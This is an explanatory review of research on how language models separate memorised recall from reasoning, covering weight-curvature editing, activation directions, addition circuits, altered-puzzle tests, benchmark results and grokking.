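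Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for memorised text in the flattest directions rather than the sharpest, because they averaged the curvature over many examples. Suppose that a model has memorised 1,000 passages, each through its own direction. The curvature along one of these directions is 100 for the passage that uses it and zero for the other 999, so the average is 0.1. A direction that helps with the grammar of all 1,000 passages, and has a curvature of 1 for each, has an average of 1. This is ten times as high, even though each passage is far more sensitive to its own direction than to the shared one. Directions used for memorisation therefore look flat after averaging, compared with directions that many passages share.

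Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training data are public. For each feed-forward weight matrix W, they recorded the inputs *a* and the gradients *g* at its output, then calculated two matrices, A = E[*aa*ᵀ] and G = E[*gg*ᵀ], where E is the average over the text. Each pair of eigenvectors, one from G and one from A, defines a direction in W, and the product of their eigenvalues approximates the average curvature of the loss along that direction. They rewrote W as a sum of these directions, ranked them by curvature, and deleted the flattest, keeping enough to preserve 60% of the total curvature. They did this to two matrices in each of three late layers and did not retrain the model.

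After the edit, the model could complete only 3.4% of a set of memorised training passages word for word, down from 99.9%. On famous quotations, which the researchers had not used in choosing what to edit, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Another method, which requires a list of passages to forget, reduced that rate only to 60%. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 19.0 to 22.8.

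Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Type of task | Share of original performance that survived |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions, with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions, answered from the weights | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Verbatim recall | 3–16% |

The open-book and closed-book results are the most direct comparison, because both kinds of question ask for facts. The edited model could still find and use a fact in a text, but was worse at recalling one from memory. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It changed by a few points on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% relative to the original model on the chief executives of companies. This is the expected pattern if common facts share directions and rare ones have their own.

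After the edit, the model still reasoned correctly through one word problem but got the addition wrong. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original model worked out that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse 160, and added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 260. The edited model wrote the same steps, including 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220.

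The scores show a similar split across many problems. On the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, the model's score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while on computer science it went from 26.1% to 26.3%. The slight gains on some logic tests are weaker evidence. In one of Merullo and colleagues' examples of improved logic, both versions of the model wrongly evaluate "False or not (True)" as true. The edited version reaches the right final answer only because it also combines the two halves of the expression differently.

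A flat direction could hold memorised sums, but it could also hold a precise mechanism that the model uses only for calculation. Either would have low average curvature, because few inputs depend on it. Merullo and colleagues say that they cannot tell from their results which is the case. Later work shows that low-curvature directions can hold skills. *CurvDelta* (2026) restricts further training to directions that are flat for the abilities it aims to preserve, and models trained this way still improved at mathematical reasoning and programming.

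### One direction for recall and reasoning

Weights are fixed once training ends, but activations change with every prompt. At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of numbers, typically several thousand of them, which can be treated as a point in space. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded this point at the last token of a question, just before the model began to answer. They averaged the points for questions that call for reasoning, did the same for questions that call for recall, and subtracted one average from the other:

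*r* = mean(reasoning questions) − mean(recall questions)

The result is a direction that points from the recall questions towards the reasoning questions. The questions included school mathematics in several languages, trivia, and MMLU-Pro questions that GPT-4o had rated from 0 for pure recall to 1 for pure reasoning. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the two groups fell largely on opposite sides of a boundary, whatever the subject or language. Questions with higher ratings also tended to lie further along the direction, with a rank correlation of 0.84 in Llama3-8B and 0.75 in Mistral-7B. Programming problems, which need both abilities, lay near the boundary, so the direction seems to reflect a gradual change from recall to reasoning rather than a sharp division.

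To test whether the direction affects answers, Hong and colleagues added a multiple of *r* to the activations while the model ran. Pushing towards reasoning raised accuracy by 0.9 to 15.5 percentage points on the MMLU-Pro reasoning questions, and by 0.8 to 4.1 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Pushing the other way improved recall of obscure facts by 0.8 to 2.2 points. In one case, Llama3-8B originally answered that a sound wave with four times the frequency travels at a quarter of the speed. After a push towards recall, it gave the correct answer, that the speed stays the same.

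These gains show that the direction has some effect, but the researchers already knew which kind of question they were asking, and they tuned the strength of the push. They also report that correcting the direction raised accuracy from 0 to 21% on 184 questions where the model had answered wrongly and the direction disagreed with GPT-4o's rating. Accuracy could not have fallen, because they had selected only wrong answers.

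The contrast is also mainly between types of question. A direction that separates "What is the capital of France?" from a word problem might not separate a word problem the model has memorised from one it works out. Hong and colleagues came closer to testing this second distinction when they compared GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in the same problems. Pushing the models away from reasoning reduced accuracy more on the changed problems than on the originals, which they take as a sign that the models had partly memorised the originals.

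In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) examined how much such a direction reveals and whether it survives reinforcement learning. Nabi used a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, and 400 questions, half mathematical and half factual, matched for length. A single direction identified the type of question with 99.75% accuracy, matching a classifier that used all 1,024 numbers in the representation. But a classifier given only the words in each question reached 96%. Mathematical and factual questions use different vocabulary, so the direction may largely reflect subject matter.

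Nabi then compared the base model with a publicly available version that had undergone reinforcement learning on GSM8K. The best direction, recalculated for that version, still separated the questions with 99.5% accuracy, but it differed from the base model's direction. The cosine between the two averaged 0.45 across the layers, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees (a cosine of one would mean no change).

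This matters for methods that use the direction in training. For example, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) rewards a model for exploring new answers that lie towards reasoning, but Nabi notes that the paper measures the direction only once and keeps it fixed. Nabi's result is a reason to remeasure the direction during training, but it doesn't show that a fixed direction stops being useful. Even in the base model, two ways of calculating the direction gave results with a cosine similarity of only about 0.73 in the middle layers, yet both separated the questions nearly perfectly.

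Nabi also did not test whether the direction affects the model's answers, and information that researchers can read from activations may play no part in producing the output. *COMPASS* (2026), for example, reports a direction that separates a model's correct attempts from its incorrect ones. Many attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, contained a readable signal of correctness, but only a few passed it on to the output. The steering experiments are therefore better evidence than the near-perfect classification, but they show only that the direction influences how well a model handles different kinds of question, not that it selects between two separate mechanisms.

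### How models add

Arithmetic is the hardest ability to classify as recall or reasoning. It has exact general rules, yet removing the flat directions impaired it more than factual recall in the experiments by Merullo and colleagues. Two teams have analysed how models add small numbers without writing out intermediate steps, and they describe the process differently.

Nikankin and colleagues attribute addition to a "bag of heuristics", many small rules of thumb whose effects add up. The model needed only about 200 units in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5%, for accurate arithmetic, and 91% of these fitted a pattern the researchers could name, such as "the first number is even". When they switched off all the units for one such pattern, accuracy on problems that fitted it fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. The model still solved most of these problems because other rules favoured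 the right answer. When the researchers switched off units for several of the rules that applied to a particular problem, the model usually got it wrong.

Llama3-8B's mistakes also fit this account. Slightly more rules applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but their combined push towards the correct answer was weaker. A procedure like carrying, applied without error, would work on all of these problems.

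Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more orderly method. They studied three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also examined, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models represent a number *a* partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles:

*a*, cos(2π*a*/T), sin(2π*a*/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

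On the circle with T = 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share one position because adding ten completes a full turn. The position therefore gives the last digit. Size and circles together trace a kind of spiral, or helix.

Adding two numbers then amounts to adding angles, as on a clock face. For 47 + 38, the circle with T = 10 places 47 at 252 degrees and 38 at 288. Their sum is 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 85. On the circle with T = 100, the angles are 169.2 and 136.8 degrees, and their sum of 306 is the position of 85. The number 185 has the same position on this circle, but the part of the representation that tracks size can distinguish the two.

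To test whether the models use this helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J, an open model from 2021, an addition problem and replaced its representation of the first number with that of a different number. They then measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. It rose by 8.3 with the full representation, by 7.2 with a helix described by nine numbers, and by 6.1 with a standard statistical summary of the same size. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring together the helices of the two numbers, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix of their sum, and later layers convert it into an answer.

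The two accounts can explain some of the same units. Nikankin and colleagues count a unit that responds when the first number is even as a rule of thumb, but it could equally be reading the circle with T = 2. The accounts disagree on whether such units form a loose collection or are parts of one calculation. Isolating the step that combines the two angles would settle this, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not do so. They also found that the helix of the sum had less effect in Llama3.1-8B, their most accurate model at 98%, and they allow that the clock may be only one of several methods in use.

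*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a wider split in the field between evidence that models use algorithms and evidence that they use heuristics, but a model may well use both. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) makes this point about comparing quantities, a related task. It found that a combination of heuristics best described the models' behaviour, but did not rule out that they also compute exact answers.

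Neither account describes a table of memorised answers, but the experiments don't show process learning in the full sense, since large training sets probably contain most sums of two numbers below 100. The models also received each number as a single token, and models that read digits separately must add in some other way. The sheep problem fits both accounts, because the deleted directions could have held some of the partial rules or part of the clock mechanism.

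Nikankin and colleagues also traced the rules through the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published intermediate versions. The rules already accounted for most of its arithmetic at step 23,000 of 143,000, the earliest version they examined that could do arithmetic well, and further training added to them gradually. They found no sign that the model had first relied on some other mechanism, such as a table, and later replaced it. They suggest that the model may have overfitted to simple strategies it found early. If so, early learning would have held back a better procedure, but training would look the same if such rules were the best the model could do in one step.

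### Memorised errors on top of a working procedure

Researchers rarely know whether a large model has memorised the answer to a particular sum. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) got round this by training small transformers on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers. They replaced 5% of the answers with random ones in which every digit was wrong. A network can fit these wrong answers only by memorising them, as with randomly labelled photographs.

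The network learned to add first. By step 4,000, it gave the correct answer to nearly all the corrupted sums, although its training data contained only wrong answers for them. After step 5,000, it began to memorise the errors. By the end of training, it reproduced nearly all of them and still added new numbers almost perfectly.

Du and colleagues then looked at how the network produced a memorised error. They converted the activations at each of the four layers into a prediction, as if that layer were the last, and checked the first digit. At the third layer, the prediction matched the correct sum about half the time and the memorised error about a tenth of the time. At the final layer, it matched the memorised error nearly every time. The network evidently still worked out the sum, then replaced the result with the memorised error at the end.

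The network had memorised 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. Before it memorised this, one of its units responded strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000. Afterwards the unit still did, except that its response to this sum had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. Du and colleagues call such exceptions "outlier heuristics". When they restored the earlier activations in the later layers, the memorised errors largely disappeared and accuracy on new sums rose to 100%.

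In a second task, memorised answers depended on steps they did not logically need. Du and colleagues trained networks on invented facts and on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again including some wrong answers in the training data. A network must identify Adam's mentor to answer correctly, but it could repeat a memorised wrong answer without doing so. Yet when they erased the mentor's identity from the activations, the networks also became worse at reproducing memorised answers, though the decline was smaller than for correct answers to new questions.

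Merullo and colleagues saw something similar in an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its pictures. Removing the flat directions cut the share of those pictures given the memorised wrong label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share given the true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. The classifier had kept much of its ability to recognise the pictures even though it had memorised wrong labels for them.

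In Du and colleagues' networks, then, memorising did not displace a procedure they had already learned. But these networks were tiny, had few errors to memorise and learned the general rule first. In grokking, networks memorise first, and whether the memorised answers then hinder learning the rule is a separate question.

Recall and reasoning are only partly separable in a trained model, unless its designers gave it a separate memory for facts. Merullo and colleagues removed most verbatim recall and left logical reasoning almost intact, but disrupting a reasoning step in Du and colleagues' networks also damaged recall. This asymmetry makes sense if networks often store specific items as small adjustments to mechanisms they also use for general purposes. Arithmetic and factual recall are harder to separate, because the weights that few inputs use may hold either a stored answer or a step in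 a precise calculation.

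## When models answer from memory instead of from the problem

Recall and reasoning overlap inside a model, but they can lead to different answers. Researchers separate them by taking a problem that was probably in the model's training data and changing it slightly, so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. These perturbation tests don't require access to the weights, so they work on commercial models as well as open ones.

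### One puzzle in two versions

A well-known puzzle puts three ants on the corners of a triangle. Each ant picks a direction at random and walks along the edges. How likely are two ants to meet head-on? Each ant has two choices, so there are 2³ = 8 equally likely combinations. The ants avoid each other only if all three go clockwise or all three go anticlockwise, which is 2 of the 8 combinations, so the probability of a meeting is 1 − 2/8 = 3/4.

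*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) changed the puzzle so that all the ants walk clockwise. They follow one another round the triangle and never meet, so the answer is 0. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4.

A model that remembers 3/4 and a model that counts the combinations give the same answer to the original puzzle, but they should give different answers to the edited one. The edit also makes the puzzle easier, so a model that could solve the original should be able to solve the new one. A model that reasoned badly about the new puzzle might answer 1/2 or 1/8, but 3/4 is the correct answer to the original, which suggests that the model remembered it.

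In their explanations, however, the models counted the eight combinations, found the two in which the ants never meet, and reached 3/4 by a valid calculation. The same method would work for four ants on a square, so it counts as a procedure in the sense used here. The models seem to have taken the problem itself from memory. A model that fails a perturbation test has therefore answered a familiar problem instead of the one it was given, but it may still have a procedure for solving either.

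### Altered puzzles and riddles without a trick

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known logic puzzles by hand, altering numbers or conditions so that the answer changed. In one variant of the puzzle about measuring out four litres with jugs, one jug already holds exactly four litres. The correct number of pours is zero, but a model's answer was one.

They tested eleven models, the newest from May 2025. The best models solved nearly all the original puzzles. On the variants, scores averaged about 42% and ranged from 22.1% for Mistral 7B to 59.7% for OpenAI's o3. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%. GPT-4o scored only 29.5%, well below the 49.7% of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. Each puzzle has about six variants, so misreading one familiar puzzle can lower a model's score by several points, and small differences between models mean little.

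Ten reasoning models from 2025 did even worse on 158 edited Chinese problems. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 28.2%, with every model between 23% and 34%. One problem asks how many corners a square has after someone removes one of its sides. The expected answer is four, but models often answered five, which is the answer to the better-known puzzle in which someone cuts off a corner.

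Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, went further and removed the trick. One riddle offers a choice of three doors, which lead to a fire, an assassin, and a lion that hasn't eaten in three years. The lion's door is safest because the lion must be dead. In the edited version, the first door leads to an empty room and the lion hasn't eaten in three days, so the empty room is the obvious choice. The researchers call this kind of question a "riddle riddle" because it looks like a riddle but needs only a literal reading.

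They wrote 30 pairs like this and asked nine models each question ten times, requesting one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. They also gave six of the questions to each of 100 people. To find out which riddles the models had memorised, they showed each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word.

| Who answered | Genuine riddles correct | Riddle riddles correct | Riddles recited almost word for word |
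|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | – |

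On average, the models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right and 50.7% of the riddle riddles. People did better on the riddle riddles than on the genuine ones. This difference doesn't show in overall accuracy, which was 67.9% for the models and 65.8% for people.

The models looked for a trick in 49.7% of their answers to the trick-free questions, and this accounted for 90.8% of their mistakes on those questions. People looked for one in 11.6% of their answers. The rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was only about 3%, while the estimates for the other models ranged from 36% to 78%.

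The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the edited version. An increase of one standard deviation in how closely a model reproduced the text multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on the original riddle and by 0.76 on the edited one.

But a model that has memorised a riddle can still solve an edited version of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each recited 43% of the riddles almost word for word, yet one got 86.0% of the edited versions right and the other 34.6%. The difference must come from how they use what they remember.

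### When the question leaves something open

In these tests, every edited problem is supposed to have one correct answer. Other researchers have removed part of the problem, leaving too little information to determine an answer.

In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) used GSM8K, a set of school word problems that usually end with a question. They deleted the final question from each problem and counted how often a model still gave the original answer. In one problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase its value by 150%. The deleted question is "How much profit did he make?" The original answer is $70,000, because the value rises by $120,000 to $200,000 and Josh has spent $130,000.

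Without the question, thirteen models still answered GSM8K problems correctly between 20% and 37% of the time, compared with 64% to 97% when the question was present. GPT-4o scored highest without the question, at 36.6%, and o3 scored 35.2%. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on memory or pattern matching, and they suspect that GSM8K or very similar problems were in the training data. Such contamination is a well-known problem with mathematics benchmarks.

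The result doesn't establish this, because the missing question is often easy to guess. Profit is an obvious thing to ask about in a story about buying and repairing a house, so a model could work out $70,000 without ever having seen the problem. Sun and colleagues didn't control for this. They could have written new stories in the same style, deleted the questions, and measured how often models guessed what was missing. If models had done about as well on the new stories, memory wouldn't be needed to explain the result.

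Scoring only the final number also hides whether a model asked what it was supposed to find. Tests of missing information and abstention show this better. The models in *Wrong with Confidence* rarely pointed out that something was missing, and *AbstentionBench* found that models trained to reason were worse at abstaining, with abstention falling by 24% on average. When a question leaves something open, models usually answer it instead of asking or declining, and the tests can't reliably show how many of those answers are recalled and how many are guesses.

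Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this to the way developers score models. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so guessing is better than declining whenever *p* is above zero. If a wrong answer loses one point, the expected score of a guess becomes *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so guessing is better only when *p* is above one half. Most benchmarks use the first rule, so training a model to do well on them encourages guessing, regardless of what the model has memorised.

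A problem can also have one correct answer but several ways to reach it, and we can't see which one a model used if it answers without showing any working. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied such answers in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. They made three open reasoning models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, immediately answer 250 GSM8K problems in eleven languages. In English, French and Chinese, the largest model was right on about a fifth of its first attempts. On much harder competition problems, immediate answers were rarely right.

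A correct immediate answer could come from memory or from a calculation inside the network. To find out which, Liu and colleagues took the problems that a model had answered correctly at least once in ten immediate attempts, changed one number in each, and checked whether the model still gave the old answer. In English, models gave the old answer for 27% to 32% of the problems, depending on the model. When they could reason first, this fell to between 16% and 25%.

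These figures overstate recall, because about 10% of the edits left the correct answer unchanged. The researchers' conclusion that the models mostly recompute their answers is also uncertain, because the test counted only how often the old answer returned, and a model that gives a different answer may have made a new mistake. In another version, the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, and the models answered 70% to 86% of them correctly in English without showing their working. So the models weren't relying on exact wording, though a model can remember the content of a problem without its wording.

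### Other explanations for the mistakes

Some edited puzzles are ambiguous. In the full wording of the ant puzzle, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", which is odd because only one direction is specified. One of the models that answered 3/4 wrote that it had assumed each ant picks a direction at random. Someone who knew the original puzzle might also think the phrase was a slip. If the model treated it as one, its mistake was to correct an error that wasn't there, though it did state its assumption.

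The answer keys can also be too strict. In one riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish, and one of the fathers says that is enough for one each. The solution is that there are only three people, a grandfather, a father and a son. Fascendini and colleagues changed the catch to four fish and accept only four people as the answer. But three people could also have one each, with one fish left over.

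Such problems can be common even in very simple questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote families of closely related simple questions for a benchmark, and kept 251 families in which at least three of four people had solved the first question. They then checked these families for ambiguity, wrong answers, unfaithful variants and grading problems, and removed 115 (46%). Puzzle sets that are checked less thoroughly may well contain many faulty items, so a model that scores 60% was not necessarily wrong on the other 40%.

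An edit can also make a problem harder. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to GSM8K problems without changing the correct answers. With one irrelevant sentence containing numbers, o3's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 95.7%. With twice as many irrelevant sentences as original ones, o3 fell to 93.9%, and Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, fell from 63.5% to 12.0%. Sentences without numbers lowered accuracy less. Recalling the old answer would have helped, so these losses come from distraction rather than recall. A drop in accuracy after an edit is therefore weak evidence of memorisation unless the wrong answers match the answers to the original problems.

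People make similar mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and it works much like a perturbation test. The comparison between people and models in The Riddle Riddle is uneven. The models had memorised many of the riddles, but few participants seem to have known them, and the researchers excluded the eight responses where they did. People who had never heard a riddle had no stock answer to give. A fairer comparison would teach people the original riddles first and then test them on the edited ones.

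Expecting a trick may be reasonable, since questions that sound like riddles nearly always have one. Fascendini and colleagues accept this but reply that the models still fail to check whether the question they are given has one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results support this reply by showing that a model can have learned the riddles and still answer the edited questions as written.

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) challenges the memory explanation more directly. It tested four models on the effects of 40 real policies that economists and other social scientists had studied. If models looked up such results, they should do better on famous studies, but a study's citation count did not predict accuracy (p = 0.84). In one of the most cited studies in its field, daycare centres introduced fines for parents who collected their children late, and lateness increased. The models were right about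 this effect only 39% of the time.

Familiarity could still make a difference. He chose only studies prominent enough to be in the training data, so all of them were fairly familiar. Forty cases are also too few to rule out a moderate effect, and academic citations are a poor measure of how often a finding appears in ordinary text. Fascendini and colleagues measured familiarity more directly, by testing what each model could recite, and found clear effects.

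The policy cases also work the opposite way from a perturbation test, because a model that remembered the study would get the answer right. A model that predicts that fines reduce lateness has followed a general expectation instead of the study's specific result, which it may never have stored or may have stored and failed to use. Models can therefore fail by relying too much on general rules as well as by relying too much on memory, and they have to judge which one a question requires.

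### Where the strongest models stand

A model has no stock answer to recall when a problem is entirely new. ARC-AGI-3, a test introduced in March 2026, consists of small puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by trying things out. The leading models scored below 1% at its launch, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it sees at each step. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep.

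The harness makes a large difference to the score. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the likely reason, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's engineers let that model keep its previous reasoning and switched on compaction, which condenses a long history so that the model can continue. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

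The harness contributed less than Constantin's title suggests. These settings preserve what the model has already worked out about a game but don't supply the rules or the moves. The low scores partly reflected how much of its own earlier work a model could see, which is separate from what it had memorised in training.

Later models have scored higher. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with OpenAI's adapter (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). With the standard harness it scored 70.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, both 2026). ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra outperformed people on 96% of the levels. Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, quotes that figure in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He calls the model impressive but thinks it is unclear how robust the ability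 is.

These scores show that language models can do more than repeat solutions they have seen. They don't show whether a familiar-looking problem can still mislead the same models, because nothing in the games resembles a famous puzzle with one detail changed. The published results for Phantom Recall and The Riddle Riddle cover only earlier models.

Humanity's First Exam comes closer, because it tests whether a model that can answer a question can also answer slightly different versions of it. It has 544 very simple questions, some with pictures, in 136 families of four. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one leading model had got wrong during development. They ran each of 18 models six times on every question.

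The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. For the stricter score, a model must answer all four questions in a family correctly on four attempts each. If it was right *c* times out of six on a question, the chance that four attempts picked from those six are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. The family's score is the product of these chances for its four questions. Suppose that a model makes one mistake in its 24 attempts at a family. Its single-attempt accuracy is 23/24, or 96%. But for the question it once got wrong, the chance is C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, so its score for the whole family is only one third.

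On this measure, the five best models averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the top scorer as GPT-6.2 Astra. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get all sixteen answers right only 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61% of the time. The actual scores are much higher, so the mistakes must be concentrated in particular questions that a model repeatedly gets wrong.

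Most of those weak spots have little to do with memory. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models, and the questions were new, so they had no stock answers. Human participants also made mistakes. They got 90.8% of the first questions in each family right, which is below the best models' accuracy on single attempts, but they weren't given the variants, so their consistency wasn't tested.

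### What reasoning before answering can fix

Models are less likely to fall back on a remembered answer when they write out some working first. In Liu and colleagues' experiment in English, the 32-billion-parameter model returned the old answer 32% of the time without reasoning and 20% of the time with it. The study by He is the cleanest comparison because it used the same models with different prompts. Their accuracy was 80.8% when the prompt simply asked the question and 95.5% when it asked them to think step by step.

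The gains were smaller where the correct answer was counter-intuitive. When the models had to predict the direction of an effect, step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on unsurprising findings but only 13.8 on counter-intuitive ones, from 70.0% to 83.8%. He suggests that the models often adopt the intuitive answer in their first step and only partly correct it in later steps.

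Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared models that reason at length with models that don't. On their altered puzzles, o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 missed. The advantage was smaller for Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed, but missed 25 that the older model solved. The models in each pair also differ in training, so reasoning may not explain the whole gain.

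The low scores in The Riddle Riddle probably understate what those models can do with extended reasoning. Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the models used it, and the prompt asked for only a one-sentence explanation. However, they left the Gemini models on default settings, and Google's Pro models normally reason before they answer. Hidden reasoning may therefore explain some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead, though Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 47.0% of the trick-free questions right.

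Reasoning helps much less when a model misreads the problem at the start. The working in the answers to the ant puzzle was correct for the original puzzle, so rechecking the arithmetic would only have confirmed 3/4. More steps don't necessarily help either. The ten models that averaged 28.2% on the edited Chinese problems all reason at length, and Qwen 2.5 7B's wrong answers to Phantom Recall variants averaged 51 steps, with one running to 179. On Humanity's First Exam, extra reasoning improved answers about pictures far less than answers about text.

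Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried to correct misreading with a prompt that told models to read the problem twice, avoid memorised solutions, and check the answer against the question. The five open models improved by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points, but the best of them reached only 56.4%. Instructions at answer time seem to correct only some of the misreading. Fascendini and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning on trick-free riddles would do better or carry over to other kinds of problem.

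## How memorising and generalising compete during training

Du and colleagues' networks learned to add before they memorised any errors. In grokking, a network instead memorises its training examples long before it generalises. Researchers have studied this mostly in small networks that do arithmetic modulo a prime number, because they can identify the general solution inside such a network and watch it form. The ten runs averaged in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reached perfect training accuracy within about 500 steps, while test accuracy stayed near chance for thousands more. In most large-scale training, by contrast, performance on new data closely follows performance on the training data (*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, 2025).

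### Three phases in learning to add

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs. The network soon fitted the training pairs but did not generalise until around epoch 10,000.

They then worked out how the finished network adds. It uses a version of the clock method that Kantamneni and Tegmark later found in language models: it places each number on several circles, adds the angles, and gives each possible answer *c* a score of roughly

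score(*c*) = Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

where the sum runs over five frequencies, *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Take 60 + 90, which leaves 37 after division by 113. For *c* = 37 every angle is a whole number of turns, so each cosine is 1 and the score is 5. For *c* = 38 the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to about −2. The first circle alone would barely separate 38 from 37, but the five together do so easily.

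When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Keeping only the five frequencies halved the original loss, so the rest of the network's computation was slightly harmful.

Once the researchers knew how the trained network worked, they could look for the same mechanism earlier in training. To see how well the general circuit worked by itself, they kept only the five frequencies in the network's output and measured the loss, which they called the "restricted loss". (A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation.) To see how well the network could do from memory, they removed those frequencies and measured the loss on its training pairs, which they called the "excluded loss".

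Until epoch 1,400, the network memorised its training pairs. The training loss and the excluded loss fell together, so the network was fitting them without the five frequencies. The general circuit formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400. The excluded loss rose as the network came to rely on the five frequencies even for pairs it had memorised, and the restricted loss began to fall. Training and test loss stayed flat throughout, so the usual curves did not show the change. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the network lost its memorised solution. Its weights shrank sharply and the test loss suddenly dropped.

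The late jump in test accuracy therefore came at the end of a gradual process. By epoch 9,400 the general circuit was already in place, but the memorised weights probably still overrode its answers on unseen pairs. Nanda and colleagues could see this only in hindsight, because both measurements require the frequencies that the finished network uses. They could not predict when a network would generalise.

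### Why a penalty on large weights favours the general circuit

A network that has memorised its training set has almost no training loss left to reduce. In these experiments, however, training also applied weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so gradient descent was reducing

total loss = training loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. A memorised solution can have a training loss near zero and still not be a minimum of this total, because another solution may fit the data equally well with smaller weights.

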